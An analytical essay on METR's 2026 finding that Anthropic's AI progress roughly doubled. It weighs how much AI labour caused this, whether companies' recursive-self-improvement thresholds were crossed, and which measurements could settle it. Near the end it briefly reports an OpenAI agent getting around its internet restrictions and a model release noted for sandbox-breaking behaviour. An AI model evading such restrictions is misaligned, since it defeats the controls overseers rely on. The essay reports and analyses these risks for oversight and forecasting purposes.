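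The estimate depends partly on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. METR could place such models on the same timeline as released ones by dating them from the day most employees got access. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in its document on Haiku 5.5, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

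The unreleased models also make a lasting rise in the pace of progress more plausible. Mowshowitz notes that, from the released models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise rose at its usual pace, which would be weak evidence of feedback.

The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, its estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't rule out a very small acceleration.

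METR's overall judgement is therefore less precise than the interval. Most of the project's staff thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The team did not fully agree on this judgement, which also draws on the redacted evidence.

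The estimate also depends on the choice of baseline. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The first explanation would make the recent acceleration look too large, and would account for the whole gap if Anthropic's earlier rate of progress was about a third higher than measured.

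Placing the break in October 2025 also makes the result sensitive to a few models released around that date. If an analyst picks a date because the scores seem to bend there, chance variation will tend to exaggerate the bend. Moving the date could change which causes look important, since a new training method might come before one possible break but after another. A stronger test would fix the date in advance and check whether the faster rate continues in later models.

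Finally, the index mostly measures tasks with answers that are easy to check. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Research includes many of these, such as deciding which surprising result deserves another month of work. However, METR also saw signs that growth in AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, according to the German version of its text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The index's narrow range of tasks could therefore make the estimate too high or too low.

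### From faster to faster because of AI

METR began the project expecting no large acceleration. Improvements get harder to find, and much past progress came from growing compute, so a marked speed-up would probably need some other input to grow very fast. METR concluded that AI labour was the most likely such input. Its rough guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

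The most obvious rival explanation is larger training runs. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post about the jump in capability with Mythos Preview, considers whether Anthropic had used more training compute than its usual trend. If so, progress might slow again once compute returned to trend. The model reportedly belonged to a new tier, larger than the company's Opus models. METR had the internal figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

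That finding doesn't rule out other kinds of compute as a cause of the speed-up. If Anthropic had expanded its experimental compute unusually fast, its researchers could have tested more ideas even without better AI. Hiring could have a similar effect. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed.

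The interviews suggest a plausible way that AI could have sped up development. Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they could try far more ideas. METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, although it gave little weight to the staff polls of individual productivity. Staff said that most of the help still came from AI assisting people rather than working alone.

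The timing makes it less likely that AI is the sole cause. METR thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration it measured began, and that AI's share grew afterwards. The 80% therefore applies to October 2026 and is not AI's share of all the extra progress since October 2025.

An earlier acceleration shows that a change of pace is weak evidence of its cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several public measures sped up in 2024, apparently with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A separate Epoch AI analysis estimated that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This speedup was almost exactly the size of METR's result, but it came before AI could do much research. Evidently, a new training method can double the pace by itself, at least for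 a while.

If AI caused 80% of the increase in the pace of progress, as METR's figure implies, we can estimate how much AI speeds up progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.18. AI therefore makes progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 ÷ 1.18). If AI's share were only half, the factor would be 1.3.

These factors apply to all progress, including the part that comes from growing training compute. Suppose growing compute supplied half of the old pace and still supplies the same amount. Progress from other sources would then have had to rise from 0.5 to 1.4 times the old overall pace to account for the new one. Without AI it would have risen only to 0.68, so AI would have had to make this part about twice as fast. Under Greenblatt's rough formula for research speed, that requires an uplift of about 3.7.

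This is more than the 1.6 to 3 that seemed likely for mid-2026. Uplift may have risen by October, when staff had better models. The mismatch could also mean that AI's share is below 80%, or that the acceleration looks larger than it is because the baseline was slow. On the available evidence, AI is a major cause of the current pace, but 80% is somewhat high.

### Why the public trend looks steady

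Epoch AI's public data show little sign of a second acceleration. Using data up to the start of September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its earlier estimate, using data only to December 2025, was about 15 points a year. If the whole industry had doubled its pace in October 2025, the later estimate should have been clearly higher.

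Unreleased models can explain part of the difference, because progress appears in public data only when a company releases a model. But a constant delay would not hide an acceleration for long. Suppose a company's internal models improved by 14 points a year until October 2025 and by 26.6 points a year, 1.9 times as fast, after that. If the company released every model after a two-month delay, its public models would be about 9 points above the old trend by September 2026.

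The delay would have to grow from two months to more than six for the public trend to stay at 14 points a year. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, it would have to grow to only about four and a half months. Model 2 finished training in July and was still unreleased in early November, so a growing delay is plausible, though one long enough to hide a full doubling is harder to believe.

Comparing one company with the whole industry probably explains much of the rest. Epoch AI's trend follows the best model from any developer. If Anthropic had been behind and then caught up, its progress would have sped up more than the industry's. METR's figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers, which fits this explanation.

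The two indices may also measure somewhat different things. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would raise its scores on them relative to its scores on Epoch AI's independent tests. If this optimisation had increased since 2025, it could make progress appear to accelerate. A single line fitted from September 2024 also averages the faster months with the slower ones before them, so it would show only part of any recent change.

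Public data therefore fit a moderate acceleration across the industry better than a full doubling, but they are also consistent with a doubling inside Anthropic. The two accounts will be easier to tell apart once the unreleased models, or successors at least as capable, are public. If outside tests then place those models where METR's faster trend predicts, the case for an acceleration will be much stronger.

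Evidence from other companies is mixed. Google DeepMind reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its research, and Naam found little improvement in OpenAI's records of real research tasks. These companies may be behind Anthropic, use AI differently, or measure its effect differently. Whatever the reason, METR's result is not a substitute for results from these companies.

### Anthropic's reply and its interests

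Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other laboratories go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. He also called the details commercially sensitive and promised a report with the company's own analysis in the following weeks.

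Both reasons can be genuine, but the commercial one is awkward because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month, and evidence that its models improve unusually fast could attract investors. METR was independent and took no payment, which limits the risk that it favoured the company. But Anthropic produced the data, chose what to withhold from METR, and decided which evidence the public could see.

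Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic was not simply exaggerating. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and judged this more likely to be too high than too low. METR read both versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports. McCandlish said that the company had started the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected further acceleration.

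METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Whether the acceleration would sustain itself is a separate question.

### Who changed their minds

The assessment surprised many people who follow the subject closely, including some at METR. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier, mainly because of METR's findings. A central estimate near two gave people who had expected a smaller speed-up good reason to revise their views, particularly because the evaluators had also expected less.

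Mowshowitz changed his view only slightly, because he thought METR's result mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. He pointed to Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5, which had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. The confirmation is still valuable because METR, unlike the companies, had no stake in making these claims.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford concluded instead that outsiders can see the acceleration only if they include the unreleased models. The full 1.9 does depend on those models, but outsiders have no independent scores for them, which makes the claim harder to test. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, extrapolated from a separate set of Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating it fully by the end of that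 year. The METR result partly supports his starting point but doesn't show that the trend will continue.

Sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly objected to the redactions and to Anthropic's growing spending on compute. METR's finding that training compute grew at a steady rate partly answers the objection about compute, because steady growth would not by itself explain why progress sped up. The finding does not address the redactions, and anyone who distrusts METR's reading of the hidden evidence can rely only on the benchmark analysis. That analysis gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and the low end would mean almost no acceleration.

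### What a doubled pace implies for the threshold

A feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration can still double the pace of progress, as long as a company keeps adding staff and chips. Suppose these additions alone would improve its models by 12 points a year, and each point of progress adds another half point because better models help more with research. The first 12 points then lead to 6 more, those lead to 3 more, and so on, for a total approaching 24 points a year. If the company stopped adding staff and chips, the initial 12 points a year would disappear and progress would slow.

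The same reasoning applies to the growth models' condition. As long as the product of its three factors is below 1 and stays constant, the pace eventually settles at:

pace without feedback ÷ (1 − product)

This is a simplified calculation from the model, not a result METR published. Cunningham and colleagues' product of 0.56 gives a pace 2.3 times as fast as without feedback. A product of 0.2, at the upper end of Naam's estimate, gives a pace only 1.25 times as fast. METR's central estimate and its 80% share for AI imply a factor of 1.6, or a product of 0.38. Even if the true acceleration were a factor of 3 and AI caused all of it, the product would be 0.67.

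METR's result therefore counts against the lowest estimates of the loop's strength but is compatible with a loop well below the threshold. It doesn't rule out a loop above the threshold, because the formula applies only once the pace has settled, and a loop above the threshold would also reach a doubled pace at some point as it sped up. There is only a year of data since the break, and AI's share was still growing during that year, so we can't assume that Anthropic's pace has settled.

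The pace of progress over the next few models matters more than the doubling itself. If the pace stays near twice the old rate while the models get much better, the extra capability is adding little to research. If the pace keeps rising without faster growth in staff or compute, the feedback is probably strengthening or has not yet had its full effect. METR says it may have underestimated the acceleration, partly because there were signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. Its main benchmark result can't show such a rise, because it compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after.

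METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final assessment.

The absence of a bottleneck over those 12 months would also not be enough to meet the threshold, because Anthropic will presumably keep hiring and adding chips, which can relieve a shortage before it slows research. The threshold concerns what would happen without those additions.

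## Have the companies' own thresholds been crossed?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy with thresholds for AI that speeds up or automates AI research. Only Anthropic's threshold is in dispute. The company maintains that it has not crossed it, but Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks METR's November findings show that it has. METR's central estimate is just short of the doubled pace that would meet Anthropic's threshold, so whether the company has crossed it depends on how one reads the policy and how much one trusts the estimate.

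### What Anthropic's policy requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to cross the threshold. One is that models can replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. That has not happened, judging by METR's understanding in October, reported by ETV Bharat, that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

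The other way to cross the threshold is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is either the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research rather than to more staff or compute, so that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

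Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be 81-fold. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate in a single year. The requirement is therefore much stricter than doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic warns against confusing the two.

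The company has had trouble wording this threshold. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) explains on its page of policy updates that it clarified this in April. In July it addressed a harder case, in which other sources of progress decline so much that the pace without AI would be half its old level, and AI doubles it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because such a trend might continue rather than speed up. The threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", so its purpose is close to that of the threshold of self-sustaining acceleration.

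Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, make the final decision on the company's risk reports, including whether it has crossed the threshold. Finding that it has would not automatically stop development. But if the company then heavily redacted its next risk report, it would have to show at least one outside reviewer a nearly unredacted version, and the reviewer would publish comments. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations, for example if it has a model past the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The people who decide therefore run a company that would lose some secrecy, and possibly some time, if they found that it had crossed.

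### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This level measures how much a model helps researchers, so a company could reach it without its models improving any faster. OpenAI's leadership decides whether a model has reached it, with advice from an internal safety group. A High rating requires stronger security.

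OpenAI defines "Critical" as fully automated AI research. A model can reach this level by being a superhuman research scientist, or by sustaining for several months a pace at which a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Even the upper end of METR's estimate for Anthropic, 2.8 times, is far below that fivefold pace. OpenAI committed to halting further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It may have revised these definitions since.

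In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* stated that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the High threshold for self-improvement. That decision covers only those models, and OpenAI has released stronger ones since. By August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to *2027*, a newsletter post by therandomarchivist on the pace of AI development. Running time is a poor guide to usefulness, though, because it includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. In September, the company announced an "automated research intern" that handles well-defined research tasks under human direction.

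The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate levels for acceleration and automation. Google reaches the acceleration level if AI use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, but the framework gives no figure for "substantially". The automation level requires AI that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. Internal governance bodies assess the evidence, and reaching a level calls for tighter security and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe enough to use.

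Google DeepMind reported that it had seen no significant end-to-end acceleration, which implies that it hasn't reached the acceleration level. But according to therandomarchivist, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors two weeks after Sergey Brin's "RSI treadmill" remark that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster. Both statements can be true if the improvement is small, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is small enough, because the threshold has no number.

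### The verdicts of 2026

On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, which concerned the ability to automate entry-level AI research. But it admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic says adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

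Anthropic's February risk report argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed this argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support it. Besides the problems with the staff survey, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. More fundamentally, the argument did not account for the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated.

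METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The tests are stronger evidence, since a company might not announce that it had automated its own research. METR kept its criticism in an updated version of its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

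In its August risk report, Anthropic did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at Anthropic, had not used its power to request an external review, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed the report anyway and judged its public version an understatement. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, but Anthropic again found no sustained doubling caused by AI.

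METR published its estimate of 1.9 on 5 November. Cotra, who had not worked on the investigation, compared her colleagues' report with Anthropic's policy. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, she wrote that "it looks like" the company had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. This was her personal reading rather than a finding by METR.

Within days Anthropic reached the opposite verdict, deciding that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the threshold. Help Net Security covered the model's release on 10 November in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic could not be confident of this verdict after METR's report.

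The two verdicts are partly about different models. Mowshowitz says METR's 1.9 refers to Model 4, an internal model, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the earlier Model 3. He considers the two reasonably close in capability, and the version of Model 3 that METR tested was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. The difference therefore leaves only a little room for both verdicts to be right. A finding that Mythos 5.2 hasn't crossed the threshold also doesn't settle whether Anthropic's best internal model has.

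The analysis that McCandlish promised in reply to METR is supposed to cover where Anthropic stands in relation to the policy. The company does not appear to have published it by late November.

### How close is 1.9 to a doubling?

METR guesses that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, and there are two ways to calculate an AI-attributable pace from that guess. Adding 80% of the increase to the old pace gives about 1.7 times the old pace at METR's central estimate, and about 2.4 times at the upper end of its interval, which is 2.8. Dividing the pace with AI by the pace without it is stricter, and gives 1.6 and just under 2.1.

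The policy's wording requires the overall pace to double and AI to be a substantial part of the reason. It doesn't require either calculation. If the pace doubled and 80% of the increase was due to AI, that would probably qualify, even though the AI-attributable pace would be only 1.8 times the baseline.

The table compares these readings. For the last column, METR's confidence interval serves as a rough probability distribution. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 1.9 to 2.8 is 1.96 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.2. The chance that the true pace is above a required value is then:

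1 − Φ(ln(required pace ÷ 1.9) ÷ 0.2)

| What has to double | At 1.5 | At 1.9 | At 2.8 | Overall pace required | Chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pace, with AI a substantial cause | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 40% |
| Old pace plus AI's contribution | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.25 | 20% |
| Pace with AI divided by pace without it | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.67 | 4% |

These illustrative percentages hold AI's share at 80%, a guess, and leave out METR's uncertainty about how to scale the difficulty of test tasks. Still, they show how two people with the same data could disagree. Anthropic's August statement compared research with and without AI, as in the last row, while Cotra applied the policy, whose wording fits the first row.

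The policy also lets Anthropic count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed, and doesn't specify how far ahead it may look. METR saw a significant risk of even faster acceleration. According to therandomarchivist, Anthropic's own safety planning describes it as plausible that AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. That is weaker than expecting it, but the pace is already near 1.9, so even a small further rise would be enough to reach a doubling. Someone who expects that rise within a few months can reasonably conclude that Anthropic has met the condition.

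The choice of baseline supports Anthropic's verdict. The policy sets the threshold at double the fastest extended rate of progress that the company has observed without much help from AI. METR's comparison used Anthropic's own earlier models. When it included other developers, its estimate fell to 1.4, which is below the threshold on every reading. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, adds that Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI on Epoch AI's index, which may explain some of its faster progress. The policy excludes gains from other causes such as extra compute, and it would be odd to treat catching up with a rival as the onset of recursive self-improvement.

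Cotra's reading is defensible, particularly if expected progress counts, but the numbers are also consistent with other readings. Anthropic's position is harder to defend if it means the company can confidently rule out a crossing. With a central estimate of 1.9 and an upper bound of 2.8, the company can say only that a crossing has not been shown.

### What a yes or no would establish

A policy verdict is either yes or no, and the probability at which it changes depends on the burden of proof. Under the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from a threshold. Someone who believed there was a 40% chance of a crossing could not have made that case. Under the current wording, the company has crossed this threshold only if it determines that it has, so the same person could honestly answer no. Mowshowitz complains that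 Anthropic gathers a lot of data for these decisions and then goes by "vibes". Publishing a probability would at least let outsiders see how close each decision was.

Even if everyone agreed that the companies' thresholds had been crossed, this would not show that acceleration had become self-sustaining, because Anthropic measures the pace while its staff and chips keep growing. In the simplified growth model, a feedback strength of 0.5 is enough to double the pace, and OpenAI's fivefold pace would require only 0.8. Both are below 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

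Even if everyone agreed that Anthropic's pace of progress had not doubled, the company could still have crossed a recursive self-improvement threshold. Gains take time to feed back, so a laboratory could cross that threshold while its measured pace was only 1.5 times the old one. Growth in compute might also slow just as the feedback became strong enough to sustain itself, keeping the overall pace below double for some time. Anthropic could test whether its acceleration sustains itself only by estimating how fast its models would improve with staff and chips held fixed, and its policy doesn't require that estimate.

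## What evidence would change the estimate, and by how much?

An observation should multiply the odds that AI has crossed the threshold by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if AI has crossed divided by its probability if AI has not. The growth model of Cunningham and colleagues gives roughly a 20% chance of a crossing, or odds of 0.25. Starting from there, a ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 0.5, which raises the probability to 33%. A ratio of 1.2 raises it only to 23%, while a ratio of 5 raises it to 56%. Ratios below 1 lower the probability, so a ratio of 0.5 reduces it to 11%.

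An impressive fact can have a likelihood ratio close to 1, in which case it should barely change the estimate. Claude writes most of Anthropic's merged code, but it would probably do so by now whether or not AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. Ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent, so three accounts of the same Anthropic data should count once. Three independent findings, each with a ratio of 2, would raise an estimate of 20% to 67%.

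### How much a doubled pace is worth

A loop below the threshold can also double the pace of progress while a company keeps adding staff and chips. If AI caused all of Anthropic's speed-up and the pace has settled, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies a loop strength between 0.23 and 0.67, where 1 is the threshold. With the growth model's median of 0.56 and a spread of 0.7, about 62% of the cases below the threshold fall in that range. Even if a speed-up in this range were certain after a crossing, it would be only 1 ÷ 0.62, or 1.6, times as probable as it is below the threshold. That would raise an estimate of 20% to at most 29%. The increase comes from ruling out loops below the threshold that would have settled at a pace under 1.3 or over 3.

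The ratio could be higher if the pace has not settled. If the feedback had started abruptly in October 2025, weak loops would have had too little time to speed up progress this much. A similar calculation then gives a ratio of about 3, which would raise a 20% estimate to 43%. But AI was already helping with research before then, and METR thinks other causes played a large role at the start.

Rodriguez adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have set off the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. Its persistence is good evidence of feedback but weaker evidence that AI has crossed the threshold.

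Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but whether it does is disputed. She also quotes Anthropic's share-offering filing, in which the company says it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold concerns the pace of progress, so the filing adds little to METR's measurement. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 to 2 for the doubled pace seems fair, which gives a probability of 27% to 33%.

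### How long a crossing could stay hidden

Burtsev calls rapid growth "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" of a crossing. It is not necessary because a loop that has just crossed may amplify its gains very slowly. When his reproduction number R is close to 1, an extra gain in AI's research ability grows each year by about:

h × (R − 1) ÷ (1 + h × R × τ)

Here h is the yearly rate at which research gets harder at the current pace, and τ is the length of the development cycle in years. If h is 1, the same research effort would achieve about 63% less after a year of progress, from this effect by itself. Cunningham and colleagues' inputs imply a similar value, 1.1, if duplicated work is ignored.

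With h at 1 and a half-year cycle, an R of 1.1 makes a small gain grow by 0.1 ÷ 1.55, or about 6.5% a year, so it takes about 11 years to double. An R of 1.5 makes it grow by 0.5 ÷ 1.75, or about 29% a year, so it doubles in about 2.4 years. Just below the threshold, at an R of 0.9, the gain shrinks by about 7% a year. After one year, it would be 93% of its original size, compared with 107% at an R of 1.1. No current benchmark is precise enough to detect that difference, so a recent crossing could look like ordinary progress.

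Evaluators also need time. METR had inside access, but nearly four months passed before it reported that Anthropic's July models may have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which is different from the recursive self-improvement threshold.

Burtsev's formula assumes constant research inputs, but a crossing would become visible sooner if inputs were growing. The table extends his equation to inputs that triple every year. Without feedback, that growth would just offset the rising difficulty and keep the pace constant. The table also assumes a half-year cycle and feedback that starts abruptly.

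| Strength of the loop | Pace after one year | Pace after two years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | Settles at 2 times |
| 1.0 | 2.0 times | 3.2 times | Keeps rising |

In this example, the second year distinguishes the two loops much better than the first. A pace in late 2027 more than three times the old one would be strong evidence against a loop that had stayed at 0.5. It would not prove a crossing, because a loop that had strengthened to 0.7 could eventually reach the same pace.

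### Which measurements would separate the two states

The table ranks five measurements that could settle more of the question earlier than waiting for faster progress would. The ratios are rough judgements of how much a clear result in favour of a crossing would change the estimate, after allowing for the limits of real studies.

| Measurement | Result that favours a crossing | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
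|---|---|---|---|
| Research output with staff and chips fixed | The pace still rises after a year | 10 | 71% |
| Gain from each successive model generation | At least 15% more research per ECI point | 5 | 56% |
| Randomised allocation of AI labour and compute | AI labour makes up for missing experiments | 3 | 43% |
| Research spending shares | AI labour takes about half of spending | 2 | 33% |
| Share of advances made by AI | AI makes most of them | 1.2 | 23% |

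Holding staff and chips constant would come closest to testing the definition of the threshold. A company could do this with one self-contained group that builds its own series of small models and uses each to help develop the next. By Burtsev's equation, with h at 1 and a half-year cycle, the group's pace would rise by about 20% in the first year if R were 1.3, and fall by about a third if R were 0.5. With a measurement error of about 25%, a 20% rise would be about 15 times as probable if R were 1.3 as if it were 0.5. But the same study could hardly distinguish an R of 1.1 from one of 0.9, because the result expected at 1.1 would be only about 1.15 times as probable at 1.1 as at 0.9. Results from small models may also not hold for the largest ones.

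The gain from each model generation is easier to measure, because the company can keep growing during the study. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial of how much extra capability helps researchers. For example, a company could randomly give some teams its best model and others a model four ECI points weaker, with equal numbers of chips. If each point raised research output by 15%, as the growth model requires, the teams with the better model would produce 1.75 times as much research. If each point raised it by 9%, as past staff estimates imply, they would produce 1.41 times as much. With a 10% measurement error, a result of 1.75 would be about ten times as probable under the 15% figure as under the 9% figure. The trial would still leave the return to research uncertain, so it couldn't settle the question alone.

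Benchmark gains between generations are a poor substitute for such a trial, because the measured acceleration depends on the choice of breakpoint. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic's figures show an acceleration of 1.86 if the breakpoint is the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it is the release of the next model, Opus 4.6.

### Experiments on labour and compute

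*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) argues that better data would now help more than further modelling. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the return to research in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from below 1 to above it. They say the underlying data are weak because counting published papers misses ideas from other fields, and counting only the staff and chips of AI companies misses academic research.

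They estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending. If AI multiplies research labour while compute stays fixed, and the two inputs can partly replace each other, only a third of the return counts, which brings all their central estimates of it below 1.

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. They would also test whether algorithms found in small training runs work in large ones, and measure how much progress comes from better data. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of labour, and suggest using AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost.

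An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose labour accounts for a third of research effort, the inputs can partly replace each other, and nobody duplicates work. Answers consistent with these assumptions would be about 1.26, 1.59 and 2 times as much progress, respectively. If researchers and compute were useful only in fixed proportions, and neither was in surplus, doubling one alone would add nothing. The managers' answers would still be opinions, but about a choice they face whenever they set a budget.

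Ho and Whitfill concede that only a company able to pay for a full-sized training run can test whether an algorithm works at that scale, and that the model used to interpret the experiments could still be wrong. A commenter on their post doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and preferred to study what prevents AI from automating real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data or its difficulty in learning on the job. Both kinds of study are useful, but only experiments on research output measure how strong the feedback loop is.

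### What companies could disclose

Companies could publish some useful figures without running experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, including the share of research spending that goes to compute, how companies divide their compute between uses, and how researchers spend their time. The paper rates the spending share as highly feasible because companies already track these costs.

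The most useful figure for judging whether the threshold has been crossed would be spending on AI labour for research. In the growth model, it affects both how fast research effort has grown and how much each gain in capability adds. If this labour still accounted for only a few per cent of research spending, a crossing would be hard to reconcile with the model. A large share would be less conclusive, because it would reflect what the company believes AI labour is worth, and the company could be wrong.

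Total spending on compute is harder to interpret because, as Chan and colleagues point out, it can rise when training runs get larger or chip prices change. Comparing the compute a company uses to run AI for its own research with the compute it uses to serve customers would help separate automation from ordinary growth. Staff numbers are also a poor guide, because people may become more valuable shortly before AI can replace them, so a company might keep hiring until then.

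Cunningham and colleagues list the share of technical advances produced by AI among the biggest unknowns. Knowing this share would show how far automation has gone, but it would be weak evidence about whether AI has crossed the threshold. Chan and colleagues describe a company where AI does nearly everything except set the research direction, and this one human task holds back the rest. Measures of automation would be high there even though progress was slow. Automating the last task could speed up progress dramatically but would barely change the measures.

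Many of the 14 measures lag behind events, and companies might understate automation to avoid government intervention, so outside checks would help. Another staff poll would add little. In its May review, METR blamed the weakness of Anthropic's survey partly on coarse questions and the way the company framed them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has published some figures on contributor productivity, the role of AI in development and the resources used, but the company has not said what values would lead it to limit automation.

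### Could the 2026 pauses serve as experiments?

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, the company said it would pause other training and tool use by its most capable models. A pause seems like a chance to see what happens when part of the self-improvement loop stops.

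The August pause was too short to reveal much about the threshold. At 14 ECI points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point, which is smaller than the usual uncertainty in a model's score. With a half-year development cycle, any effect on later research would appear only in early 2027, when many other things will have changed. Researchers could also keep developing ideas during the pause and catch up afterwards.

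The September pause could be more useful, because researchers may have lost their best AI tools while keeping their jobs and chips. If some teams had to go back to older models while others were unaffected, OpenAI could roughly estimate how much the newer models add by comparing the two groups' output before, during and after the pause. But an incident serious enough to stop training also diverts staff, and people can postpone the work that needs AI most. Even without those problems, the comparison would measure only one part of the self-improvement loop.

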